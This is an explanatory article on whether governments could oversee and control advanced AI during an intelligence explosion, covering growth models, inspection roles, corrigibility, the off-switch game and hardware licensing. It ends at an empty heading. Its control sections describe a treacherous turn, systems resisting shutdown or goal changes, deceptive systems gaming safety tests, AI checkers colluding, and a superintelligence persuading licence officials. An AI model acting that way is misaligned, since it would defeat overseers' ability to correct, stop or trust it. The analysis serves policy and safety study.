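# Government control of advanced AI after an intelligence explosion

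## What an intelligence explosion is, and what a government could control

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems that do AI research compress years of AI progress into months or less. It could end in superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts across most domains. The speed matters to governments because laws, inspection agencies and treaties often take years to set up, and an explosion could be over sooner. It is an open question whether one will happen and how much a government could still control once it had begun.

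### Good's machine and the automated laboratory

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, described an intelligence explosion in a 1966 article. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Earlier, Good (1962) thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

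Good's argument doesn't include rates, and a loop of self-improvement can fade as easily as it can explode. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) try to address this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They focus on software because a developer can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build.

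In their account, AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. That workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten. Frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable systems of their day, now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than present ones. The systems would also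 do much less than 20 million researchers' worth of useful work if they duplicated one another's efforts.

### The returns to research effort

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Chan and colleagues use a single number, the returns to research effort (r), to compare the growth of the workforce with the rising difficulty of the problems. If r is below 1, the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress keeps its pace. If r is above 1, each advance brings the next one sooner.

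The number r comes from a growth model that economists of innovation use. In this model, A is the quality of AI software, and two exponents govern how fast it grows. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research labour adds, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises. Once AI systems do all the research, the supply of labour grows in step with A, because better software means more automated researchers or more capable ones. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A to the power λ − β, and r is λ divided by β.

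Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data on AI progress to estimate r in three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training roughly every four and a half months. For progress to run ten times faster than today, quality has to double about eight and a half times. Starting from the current doubling time, nine progressively shorter doublings take 17 months. This gives the headline projection that about a year and a half after full automation, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

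That projection is less certain than its arithmetic implies. The 90% credible intervals behind the three estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The data also come from years in which developers were rapidly buying more computing power, so the estimates may attribute to software gains that hardware made possible. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting how many people had published papers, a crude proxy that could bias r in either direction. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Economists have checked models of this sort against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than the growth in question here. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software runs into computational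 and physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

### What could slow it down

Diminishing returns are the friction that r measures. Chan and colleagues discuss three more, on which the evidence is thinner.

Research needs data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems). If testing an idea takes proportionally more compute as the largest models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, but they might if small experiments predict what works at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but the limits of this method are not settled. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. Developers have got round this in mathematics and coding by letting models generate attempts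 and learn from the ones that succeed, but attempts in biology cannot be checked as quickly.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and research can move no faster than the steps that still need a person. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, though nobody has good data on which tasks would be bottlenecks. Finally, some processes are slow, such as frontier training runs, which can take three months or more. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, but no one knows how far this can go.

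A more general objection is that high intelligence does not by itself produce fast results. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes three ways an agent can affect the world. It can use intelligence to discover new knowledge and act on it, apply existing know-how, or rely on control alone, meaning the actions that its permissions, tools and access allow. All three involve control, because even a brilliant system changes nothing if it cannot act. A mediocre system could do enormous harm if it had authority over a weapon.

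Luuk supports this with a model in which agents make discoveries by testing hypotheses. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and each test takes the same time whoever runs it. In this model, a smarter agent's advantage cannot exceed the ratio of the two intelligence levels, so an agent at 90% outperforms one at 10% by a factor of nine at most, however hard the problem. In simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as physical experiments are, compared with 9.4 when they were quick. When Luuk added steps that required outside authorisation, the smarter agent's advantage in the digital setting fell from 8.6 to 2.8.

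The ceiling results partly from the model's assumption that no agent can invent a quicker test, though good scientists often do. Luuk also concedes that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital domains, and AI research is mostly digital. So the argument is only weak evidence against a software explosion, except where long training runs act as slow experiments. It applies more strongly after an explosion, because a superintelligence that needed new materials or machines would still have to wait for laboratories and factories. A government that restricted access to those would keep some control over it.

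### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most direct figures. As Chan and colleagues report them, AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

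Outsiders have had one close look at how much AI is speeding up research inside an AI company. Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says that other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training.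 Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that because capabilities depend on training compute as well as ideas, ideas must arrive two to three times as fast for progress to double. Ideas in turn depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, and perhaps ten times after allowing for the easy ideas running out. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.) The same arithmetic gives sceptics some support, since a tenfold speed-up of researchers has only doubled progress.

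METR also tests public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original plot, the horizon doubled about every four months. The update adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

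Critics doubt that the horizon measures what forecasters use it for. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI, a research group, also tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

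These findings conflict less than the dispute around them suggests, because AI systems do very well where a computer can check the answer and less well where someone has to decide what is worth doing. AI research involves plenty of both kinds of work. If judgement still depends on people, the intelligence explosion may stall. If AI systems become as good at judgement as they are at coding a year or two later, sceptics will have been right about 2026 but wrong about the years after it.

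### What a government could take hold of

A government that wants to control advanced AI can act on an organisation, on hardware, or on the behaviour of the AI system itself.

A government could control the organisation by familiar legal means. A frontier developer has directors, premises and a bank account, and the law can require it to report, impose conditions on it and penalise it. But an explosion would begin with internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation, so a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale may come too late. A developer can also disclose only what its people know, and they may know less as AI systems do more of the research.

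Hardware is harder to hide. But a software-driven explosion would run on chips that developers already own, so restricting only new supplies would come too late. A government would need some means of reaching the data centres in operation, and Chan and colleagues suggest options to pause particular research workloads there. A trained AI system is made up of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. Once someone has copied the weights elsewhere, closing the original data centre would not stop the other copies from running.

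A system's behaviour is the least familiar thing for legislators to control. The two properties that matter most are alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its designers or users intend, and corrigibility, its tendency to let authorised people correct it or shut it down. A government can require developers to train for both, though without knowing whether the training has worked. It can also require external limits on where a system operates, what tools it has and what it may do with them. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, favours external limits for now because researchers understand too little about which capabilities and tendencies lead to disaster.

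An order to stop a system shows how the three depend on one another. The government needs shutdown authority, the legal power to order an organisation to stop the system. It also needs shutdown capability, the practical ability to make the order take effect, which means reaching the hardware that runs every copy. Stopping the system is also much easier if it does not resist.

### Before, during and after

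What a government can do also depends on when it acts. The transition is the period from the start of an intelligence explosion until superintelligent systems exist and are in use. Before the transition, legislatures can work at their normal speed but have only weak evidence. During it, they have better evidence but less and less time to use it. Afterward, a government has to deal with systems that may outthink its own officials, using whatever powers and tools it has by then.

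In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the middle period by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They argue that the comparison, if anything, understates the problem, because people and institutions would not speed up along with technology. For example, the American drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times today's pace, five months' worth of progress would happen in those 15 days. They think some remedies, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing on how to share power, are feasible only beforehand.

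The boundaries between the periods will not be sharp. Chan and colleagues admit that they have no precise test for when an explosion has begun, and a doubling of progress at one company could be the first months of an explosion or a temporary spurt. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a less serious threshold, the early warning for automated research set in the company's own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had crossed it, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A government waiting for an agreed signal could unknowingly pass the point of no return, after which it can no longer restrain AI development even if it wants to.

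### Degrees of losing control

A RAND report on emergency preparedness defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. Stix and colleagues collected a range of definitions, which differ in ways that matter for law. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". By the time a government is sure that a case meets this definition, it may be too late to respond. A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is far broader and covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which happens every day.

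Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. The researchers derived them by reviewing 130 works, extracting 12 concrete scenarios and placing these on two scales: severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has started).

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It falls short of the economic damage at which the United States government treats an event as a national one.
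- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

The boundaries are approximate, as Apollo says, and are drawn from only 12 scenarios. The scheme also leaves out gradual human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important, because the researchers found it too uncertain to place. That omission is serious for a government, which could lose its power to govern this way without any single event to respond to. The grading is still useful because each grade needs a different response. Deviations call for reporting and repair, bounded cases call for an emergency service, and strict cases can only be prevented.

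### The roles open to a government

- An inspector finds out what developers are building and how they use it, often through an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks.
- A licensor decides which systems a developer may train, use internally or release, and on what conditions.
- A shutdown authority orders a developer or data centre to stop a system, and needs the practical means to make the order stick.
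- An emergency responder tries to contain a system that has already slipped out of human control and to limit the damage.
- An owner runs the most advanced AI project itself, or takes over a private one.
- A treaty partner agrees limits with other states and checks that they keep to them.

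## Whether people can control a system more capable than they are

Each of these roles depends on somebody still controlling the AI system. A regulator can order a developer to correct or stop a system, but the developer can obey only if the system does what it is told. Alan Turing raised the problem in 1951. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a radio talk from that year in which he imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes a gloomier passage from the same year: at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

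The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Control Inversion* that to control a system, people must be able to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) separates control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and remedies them afterwards. Most regulation of ordinary products relies heavily on remedies. Remedies help little if a failure is permanent, so the argument about superintelligence is mainly about control.

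### The argument that control would fail

Aguirre and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both argued that people would probably lose control of a superintelligence. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system would make plans that its overseers could not check.
2. Most goals would give it a reason to avoid shutdown.
3. Its overseers would act much more slowly than it does.
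4. People would therefore keep control only for as long as the system permitted.

**Plans that nobody can check.** An AI system can quickly surpass its overseers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which states the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of the game of Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Spectators may not understand such a system's moves, but they can at least see who won.

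Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician can follow a proof they could never have discovered, and a computer can check one that no person has the patience to read. The claim that people cannot check the work of a more capable system is most plausible for plans whose effects are slow or open to dispute, such as an economic policy or the design of the next AI system. These are also the plans for which a government would most want a reliable check.

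Overseers could instead judge a system by its record, as patients do with surgeons. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explains why this might fail. A weak system with bad goals has reason to cooperate, since its developers would otherwise correct or delete it. Once it is strong enough to overcome them, that reason disappears, and it strikes without warning. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". Even a system that does not care about its own survival might accept deletion, or malfunction in some reassuring way, so that its developers place more trust in a successor with similar goals. A turn can also happen without any early deceit. A system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might do excellent work until it becomes clever enough to wire electrodes into the sponsor's brain.

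This hypothesis is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any amount of good behaviour. That does not justify believing it of a particular system, but it is a reason to seek other kinds of evidence, for instance from research into what happens inside the system when it makes a decision.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that high intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Agents with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. A system whose goal is to count sand would have a reason to keep running even if it had no fear of death, because it couldn't count sand after being shut down. Software may have even more reason to preserve its goals than to keep itself running, since a copy with the same goals could pursue them just as well.

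The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this formally in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and used decision theory to work out which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. Gallow found no reason to think the agent would be more likely than not to choose survival, and argues that Bostrom too quickly infers that it is rational to pursue whatever would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few of them try to become billionaires, because trying takes great effort and usually fails. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to accumulate power.

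Gallow did find that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its current desires and having more choices later. This is less reassuring for a government than the result about survival, because correcting a system usually means changing its goals, and the agent is biased against such changes.

Developers shape a system's goals through training, so an argument about all possible goals can't settle whether a given system would resist human control. Developers train systems to finish long and difficult tasks, which could encourage resistance because a system that lets people interrupt it finishes fewer of them. But they could also reward systems for accepting interruption. Aguirre notes that experiments have already found some AI systems resisting shutdown.

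Aguirre compares humanity to a chief executive whose fast-growing company runs fifty times faster than they do. An eight-hour day for the executive is then 400 working hours for the staff, or ten weeks. Even entirely loyal staff would have to decide nearly everything without asking. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* similarly concludes that people will lose control without any rebellion if AI systems make better decisions than they do, because people will hand most decisions over to those systems.

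However, speed helps a system only where it can act at that speed, and Luuk's simulations showed that overseers can make a system wait. Waiting costs money and may give a competitor the lead, which stops overseers from requiring it. Aguirre gives this pressure not to wait as a separate reason for pessimism. It may be the most important reason for governments, since it comes from companies and states rather than from the nature of intelligence.

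If all three premises are true, they show only that a superintelligence would have a motive to escape control and some advantages in trying. To succeed, it would also need a way out that it could find and use. A system with no access to weapons, money or other computers has fewer ways out than one that runs a country's power grid.

Pessimists answer that a motivated opponent is much better than chance at finding weaknesses. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts AI with a melted-down nuclear plant, which does terrible damage but isn't trying to spread or obstruct the clean-up. Safety engineers can tolerate a flaw that only a one-in-a-million accident would expose, but not if something cleverer than they are is looking for it. This is a good reason to distrust safeguards that have been tested only by accidents, though the stronger claim that every safeguard must fail needs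 other support.

### The theorem on containment

Some researchers have looked for that support in mathematics. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding, for any computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church separately showed that no procedure can do this for every case.

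Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world. To contain it, an overseer needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people. The overseer blocks the program if the answer is yes and allows it otherwise. The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction:

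1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its harmful step.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

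The proof is valid, but it only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. People can still tell whether some particular programs are safe. For example, a student could prove that a program that prints the date and stops is harmless.

An example used by Alfonseca and colleagues also shows that a specific case can be solved even when the general problem cannot. A "busy beaver" is a small program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops, and no general method can identify all of them. In 2016 nobody knew whether any program with five internal states could beat the record-holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none could.

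Engineers can also choose to build only programs they can verify. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works for highly restricted software, such as train scheduling, but that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that the theorem does not establish. Even Aguirre allows that formally verified systems whose capabilities expand gradually might lead to controlled superintelligence, although developers would have to reverse most of their present priorities.

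The definition of containment is also very demanding. Overseers must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one, so an overseer who kept people safe by blocking everything doubtful would fail the test. They must also decide before the program runs. An off switch doesn't require that prediction, because a timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop any program on that machine, even if no one could have known whether it would halt. The theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. People run billions of programs without a proof of safety, as the paper acknowledges, and they manage the risk in other ways.

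Other impossibility claims depend on similar definitions. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. No government controls its own civil service by that standard. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* observes, more modestly, that nobody has formally established that people can control superintelligence. The lack of a proof is a fair reason to ask developers for evidence and no reason to relax, but it does not show that control is impossible. *Don't worry about superintelligence* argues that it is rational to assume people will solve the control problem, and not to delay the benefits of AI for fear of very improbable disasters. The two sides dispute how improbable those disasters are.

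### When a system has reason to defer

If prediction cannot guarantee safety, it matters more whether a system lets people stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow or reject it.

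Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while shutdown is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the action when it is good and shuts the robot down when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving its off switch working because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

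Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability p. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so deferring yields 6(1 − p) − 4p, or 6 − 10p. This is better than the 2 from acting at once only if p is below 0.4. If the robot is more confident and puts the chance of +10 at 0.95, acting at once yields 9 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10p, so deferring is better only if p is below 0.05.

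| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10p | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10p | 5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10p | 1% of the time |

In this example, the robot defers only if the overseer is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. The robot in the first row would defer to an agency that is wrong one time in ten, but the other two would not. Because deference depends on the robot's own estimate of its error rate, a wrongly confident system is as hard to correct as a rightly confident one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off, and officials who oversee a superintelligence might be in a similar position to the toddler.

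Delay weakens a robot's reason to defer. The game assumes that waiting has no effect on the payoff, but suppose it reduces the payoff by 1 unit. The 60% robot will still defer to an overseer who errs less than 30% of the time. The 95% robot won't defer even to a perfect overseer, because its expected payoff is 8.5 if it defers and 9 if it acts. A slow government would therefore lose the deference of confident systems even if it made no mistakes.

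The model makes several assumptions that matter here:

- The robot really is trying to do what is good for the human. Developers cannot yet guarantee this, and a system with some other goal would have no such reason to defer.
- There is only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.
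- The human is at least roughly rational. In the paper, the human errs less often when more is at stake, whereas p in the example above is constant.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on just five statistics. It keeps the assumption about the robot's purpose, the one critics of AI developers doubt most.

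Designers might deliberately keep a system uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants is also less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company selling AI systems would therefore have a commercial reason to make them confident.

### Corrigibility and written commitments

Another possibility is to build in deference directly, so that it doesn't wear off as the system learns. This is the aim of research on corrigibility, a term that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Corrigibility*. Nayebi (2026) counts five conditions in their work. In plain terms, the system should:

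- shut down when the authorised person presses the button;
- have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed;
- have no incentive to get it pressed;
- pass these properties on to any systems that it builds and to later versions of itself;
- otherwise do its job as well as it would have done without the button.

Meeting all five is surprisingly difficult. If a system values finishing its task at 100 and shutdown at 0, it has a reason to block the button. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 200, it has a reason to alarm them into pressing it. If they set the value at exactly 100, the system is indifferent. It won't interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to fit one to its successor. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference is the best that the 2015 approach can achieve. Soares and colleagues themselves concluded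 that no proposal had yet met all their conditions.

Later researchers have tried different approaches. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a variant called shutdown instructability and shows that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, continued human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to users. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defends giving a system the goal of being shut down, which would remove any reason to resist. Such a system might manipulate people into pressing the button, though Goldstein argues that designers can overcome this. Developers could also train a system to compare only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it never prefers a later shutdown to an earlier one. These proposals give developers a goal but don't give inspectors a way to check whether a particular system has met it.

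Developers have begun to write similar requirements into their own rules. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Its models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In effect, Microsoft gives up the fifth condition on the list above whenever it conflicts with the others, which is sensible if customers will accept less useful models.

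But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development only from 2027. Even a final code would record only what Microsoft wants its models to do, though government inspectors could test the models against it. Legislators can impose similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act already requires a means of safely deactivating certain systems, although *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls that requirement's practical effect debatable.

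### Control that does not depend on the system's goodwill

**Hardware.** A government that cannot be sure of a system's goals can still limit the machines it runs on. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, points out that advanced chips are scarce and easy to count, and that they can have security features like those a phone uses to reject unapproved software. These could tie a chip to a known location, restrict which other chips it connects to, or cap the speed at which a model runs. They could also meter the chip's use, so that a model stops unless somebody keeps renewing its licence.

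The speed cap directly reduces a system's advantage over slower overseers. The expiring licence is cleverer, because the system shuts off if a confused or divided government fails to act, whereas an ordinary off switch would leave it running. Nobody has to predict what the program will do, so the theorem on containment is no obstacle.

The weak point is the official who renews the licence. Luuk also favours authorisation barriers, as well as dividing duties among several people and giving each system as few permissions as possible. However, Luuk's simulations model an authorisation step only as a delay for the agent. A real superintelligence might persuade the official to waive the step, or find a flaw in the chip.

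**AI systems as overseers.** People could also use AI to check AI. An AI overseer can work as fast as the system it watches, and it can help human overseers make fewer mistakes. If officials err 20% of the time on their own but 3% of the time with AI help, the 95% robot in the off-switch game again has a reason to defer to them.

Somebody then has to check the helper. If it is much weaker than the system, it may miss what the officials miss. If it is equally capable, it may have the same faults or cooperate with the system against its users. If one checker misses 10% of dangerous plans, adding a second that also misses 10% but makes unrelated mistakes would reduce the share missed to 1%, while adding a copy of the first would leave it at 10%. A government would therefore do better with two checkers of different origin than with many copies of one.

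*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that an intelligence explosion might stall because AI systems would face a control problem of their own. A system that builds a more powerful successor risks losing its resources to it. Under the paper's assumptions, a system that foresaw this would not switch the successor on. The argument depends on the successor having different goals. A system that knew how to pass on its own goals would have solved the alignment problem for itself, even though its human overseers had not, and would have much less reason to avoid building a successor.

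**Gradual trust.** Employers give new staff more responsibility as they prove themselves, and developers could treat AI systems the same way. How well this works depends on whether honest and deceptive systems would behave differently in tests. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a system is deceptive, and a test would expose half of all deceptive systems and no honest ones. Passing one test lowers the chance to 11%, and passing three independent tests lowers it to 3%. If deceptive systems can recognise a test and behave well in it, the chance stays at 20% however many tests the system passes.

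Nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real opportunity to seize power. Gradual trust is reasonable for responsibilities that people can take back, such as managing a budget with a spending limit. A perfect record is therefore a much weaker reason to hand over anything irreversibly.

**Governing experts.** People already control experts who know more than they do. Patients choose surgeons, shareholders dismiss managers, and civilian ministers command generals. Economists call these principal–agent problems, because one party (the principal) has to get another (the agent) to act in its interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the goal a designer gives an AI system to an employment contract, since neither can cover every situation. Principals cope by comparing results, asking for second opinions and replacing agents who disappoint them.

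These methods depend on facts about human agents that may not hold for AI. A surgeon cannot make a thousand copies of herself or think fifty times as fast as the hospital board, and other surgeons can give evidence against her. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws the opposite lesson from history, that a party with a large enough strategic advantage makes formal checks irrelevant and dictates what happens next.

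Both lessons are right about some cases. Institutions have often governed agents who were somewhat more capable than their principals and had rivals of similar ability, but they have done much worse when one side was far stronger and had no rival. The analogy is therefore encouraging about the early part of the transition, when several developers may have systems slightly better than the best human experts. It gives little reason for optimism about a single system that is far more capable than all the others.

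### What a government would have to provide

Control through hardware requires the right chips to be in the right data centres before an intelligence explosion begins. The government would need chip makers to cooperate, and a legal basis for refusing to renew a licence even if the developer objected to its losses. It should probably divide the power to renew licences among several officials, so that a system could not obtain a renewal by persuading only one of them.

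To use AI systems as overseers, a government needs some that the developer under inspection did not build. It also needs its own compute, staff who understand the results, and access to the inner workings of the inspected system as well as its answers. Checking corrigibility requires similar resources and access. A government can rely on a developer's promise that its models accept shutdown only if outsiders can test it, including on the versions the developer uses internally.

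Gradual trust requires a licensor that can grant permissions in small steps and withdraw them. The hardest part would be political, because the licensor would sometimes have to refuse permissions to a system that had never done anything wrong. The licensor would also need a list of things that no system may control based on its record alone, such as nuclear weapons or the training of its own successor.

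A government that relies on the analogy with human experts has to ensure that several independent systems of comparable ability exist, so that each can expose the others' faults. This would be a reason not to merge all advanced development into a single project, even a public one.

Aguirre and MIRI think that if a government concludes it cannot meet these requirements in time, it should stop anyone from building superintelligence. Aguirre argues that governments have to manage powerful general AI but should prohibit a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre adds that a ban in one country would not be enough because developers could move to another.

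## Seeing what developers are doing: reporting, inspection and AI safety institutes

All of these requirements depend on a government knowing which AI systems a developer has and what the developer does with them. This knowledge (visibility) is separate from the power to make the developer act differently (authority). A government might know about dangerous research but lack the power to stop it, or have that power but not know the research is happening.

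Knowing what developers are doing has some value even without the authority to intervene, because legislators, courts and the public can act on what inspectors find. But they act slowly, so during an intelligence explosion this knowledge is much more useful if someone with the authority to intervene is ready to use it.

### Why the first signs would be inside companies

An intelligence explosion would begin with a company's internal deployment of AI, and Chan and colleagues think substantial automation could occur with no sign of it outside the company.

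Companies also treat their internal systems differently from their public ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that customers get a model that refuses harmful requests, through an interface that limits and logs what they do. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. The internal version is usually more dangerous, and outsiders know less about it because it has no public users to complain about it and outside researchers and competitors can't study it.

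Internal use also does not always have a clear starting point. Researchers may try a model on small jobs, connect it to more tools, retrain it on the company's own code and make several variants, until the company depends on it.

### Indicators of an explosion

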